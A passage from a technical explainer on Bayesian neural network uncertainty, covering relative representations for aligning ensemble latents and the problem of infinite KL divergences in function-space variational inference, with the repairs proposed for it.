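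*It's All Relative* (Mager, Maiorca and Hansen, 2024) used this method to separate coordinate differences from epistemic uncertainty. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes the experiments in more detail. The experiments rely on the assumption that the variance of a latent across an ensemble is the sum of two independent parts, one from arbitrary coordinates and one from real differences between the models. The earlier random-rotation calculation showed that the coordinate part can dominate.

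They trained three networks from different starting weights for each of two architectures, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, on CIFAR-100. For each pair, they found a curve through weight space along which the loss stayed low, and took 21 networks from points along it. They used as many randomly chosen anchors as the latent had dimensions, 512 or 256. Their alignment score is

alignment = B / (B + W)

B measures how far apart the average latents of different inputs are, and W measures how much the latents of the same input vary across networks. The score is 1 if the networks' latents match exactly.

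Relative representations had higher alignment than the original latents in nearly every comparison. The exception was VGG-16 with Euclidean distances to the anchors instead of cosines, where alignment was lower than for the original latents over roughly the first half of the curve. Cosines worked best for VGG-16 and Euclidean distances for PreResNet-110, so neither measure was consistently better.

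The score falls as networks are added, even if their typical disagreement stays the same, because W in Maiorca's formula sums the networks' squared deviations without dividing by the number of networks. If B is 9 and the average squared deviation is 1, the score is 0.64 for five networks and 0.30 for 21. Some of the decline that Maiorca reports as networks are added along the curve could therefore come from the formula. The problem also affects the comparison with a baseline of eleven independently trained networks, but not comparisons between original and relative latents at the same ensemble size.

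The experiments show that much of the spread depends on the coordinates. They don't test whether the remaining spread predicts the networks' errors, and it might not for several reasons.

Cosine similarity exaggerates disagreement between networks when latents are short. A sideways shift of 0.1 turns a latent of length 3 by about 2 degrees and one of length 0.1 by 45 degrees. Maiorca notes this bias for latents near zero. Cosines also discard length, which Das and Chaudhari found informative about confidence. Any disagreement between the networks about an anchor affects the representation of every input.

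Comparing latents also misses disagreement between heads, such as the disagreement between the settings (2, 3) and (2, 4) of the two-weight network. Conversely, a real difference between latents can remain after alignment and still have little effect on the outputs. Kucukahmetler and colleagues used relative representations to compare networks that forecast physical and mathematical systems. They found that transformers often forecast accurately even though their latents aligned poorly with those of other networks.

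### Putting the posterior on functions

We can avoid alignment by putting the prior and posterior on functions instead of weights. A common prior is a Gaussian process, which gives the outputs at any finite set of inputs a joint Gaussian distribution. It lets us directly state a belief that the function is smooth or periodic, which is hard to express through a prior on weights.

Variational inference on functions maximizes the same kind of objective as before:

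average log-likelihood − KL(Q ‖ P)

Here Q is the approximate posterior and P the prior, both over functions. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) shows that if both come from the same network architecture, this divergence is never larger than the one between the corresponding distributions over weights. For example, a narrow Gaussian around (2, 3) in the two-weight network and its mirror image around (−2, −3) are far apart in weight space but define the same distribution over functions. A mixture of the two therefore scores no better than either alone, which removes the bias from counting equivalent peaks.

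The difficulty arises when P is a Gaussian process. For example, the network f(x) = wx has outputs (w, 2w) at x = 1 and x = 2, which lie on a line whatever the distribution of w. A flexible Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole plane, so it gives that line zero probability. The KL divergence is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to a set that has zero probability under P, so every distribution over w gets the same score of minus infinity.

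Adding weights doesn't make the divergence finite, because any network has finitely many weights and we can always check its outputs at more inputs than it has weights. Burt and colleagues prove that the divergence is infinite between networks with the usual activation functions and any Gaussian process that isn't limited to finitely many dimensions. It is also infinite between one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different widths. With a single input, a network with ten hidden units normally has ten creases and one with eleven has eleven, so the two distributions have almost no functions in common. Burt and colleagues stress that a network can still approximate a Gaussian process well, but this objective can't measure how well.

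In 2018, Sun and co-authors had warned that this divergence may be infinite and proposed a practical workaround. The exact divergence is the largest value over all finite sets of inputs. They replaced this maximum with an average over random sets and added noise to keep the divergence finite. Burt and colleagues tested the averaging on linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. Because an average is smaller than a maximum, the penalty was too weak and the approximations overfitted. On two of the three real datasets they show, the version closest to the original method was much further from the true posterior than a version that computed the divergence exactly on each random set.

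### Keeping the divergence finite

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the divergence finite by using the same network for the prior and the posterior. But the prior then comes from a distribution over weights, so we can no longer state beliefs about functions directly.

Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, use a regularized KL divergence so that the prior can be a Gaussian process. They first linearize the network around its mean weights, as in linearized Laplace, which makes the approximate posterior over functions Gaussian. They then compare this posterior with the prior at M randomly chosen inputs, called measurement points, after adding a small number g = γM to every output variance in both.

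Suppose w has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the prior makes the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 independent with variance 1. The covariance matrix of (w, 2w) has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so its determinant is zero. The KL divergence contains minus half the logarithm of this determinant, so the divergence is infinite. With g = 0.01 the divergence is 3.0, and with g = 0.0001 it is 5.3. Each further hundredfold reduction in g adds about 2.3. The part that grows as g shrinks is the same for any non-zero variance of w, so it hardly affects which variance gives the best score.

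The new objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log p(D), and a larger γ weakens the prior. Cinquin and Bamler set γ to 10⁻¹⁰ and report that a wide range of values works. Their method had the best average rank across 11 regression datasets for test log-likelihood among six Bayesian neural network methods.

A second repair replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, the squared distance is about 2.5, with no need for g. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) uses this distance, but its approximate posterior is a Gaussian process with a neural network inside it, not a distribution over the network's weights. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026)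 takes a third approach, keeping a prior on the weights and adding a penalty for functions that look implausible. The penalty amounts to a different prior on the weights, so the method needs no divergence between distributions over functions.

Function-space methods still depend on choices similar to the choice of anchors. When Cinquin and Bamler trained on FashionMNIST with random noise images as measurement points, their method detected unfamiliar images with 85.3% accuracy. With images of Japanese characters as measurement points, accuracy rose to 99.7%, but calibration error on clothing images also rose, from 0.020 to 0.042. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) report a similar sensitivity in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, which trains ensemble members to make different predictions at chosen inputs.

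The architecture still matters. Cinquin and Bamler found that small ReLU networks underfitted under smooth priors and lost their uncertainty under rough ones. Sometimes the network isn't needed, as when they predicted ocean currents from 20 measurements. Their method had a test log-likelihood of −6.6, compared with −22.7 for a similar method with a prior on weights, but an ordinary Gaussian process with the same physical knowledge did better, at −0.5.

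Working with functions instead of weights also doesn't remove the rotation when the latent itself is the output, because a self-supervised encoder and its rotated version are different functions. To make the two equivalent, we have to add a task with its own head or compare only quantities that rotation preserves, such as distances between latents.
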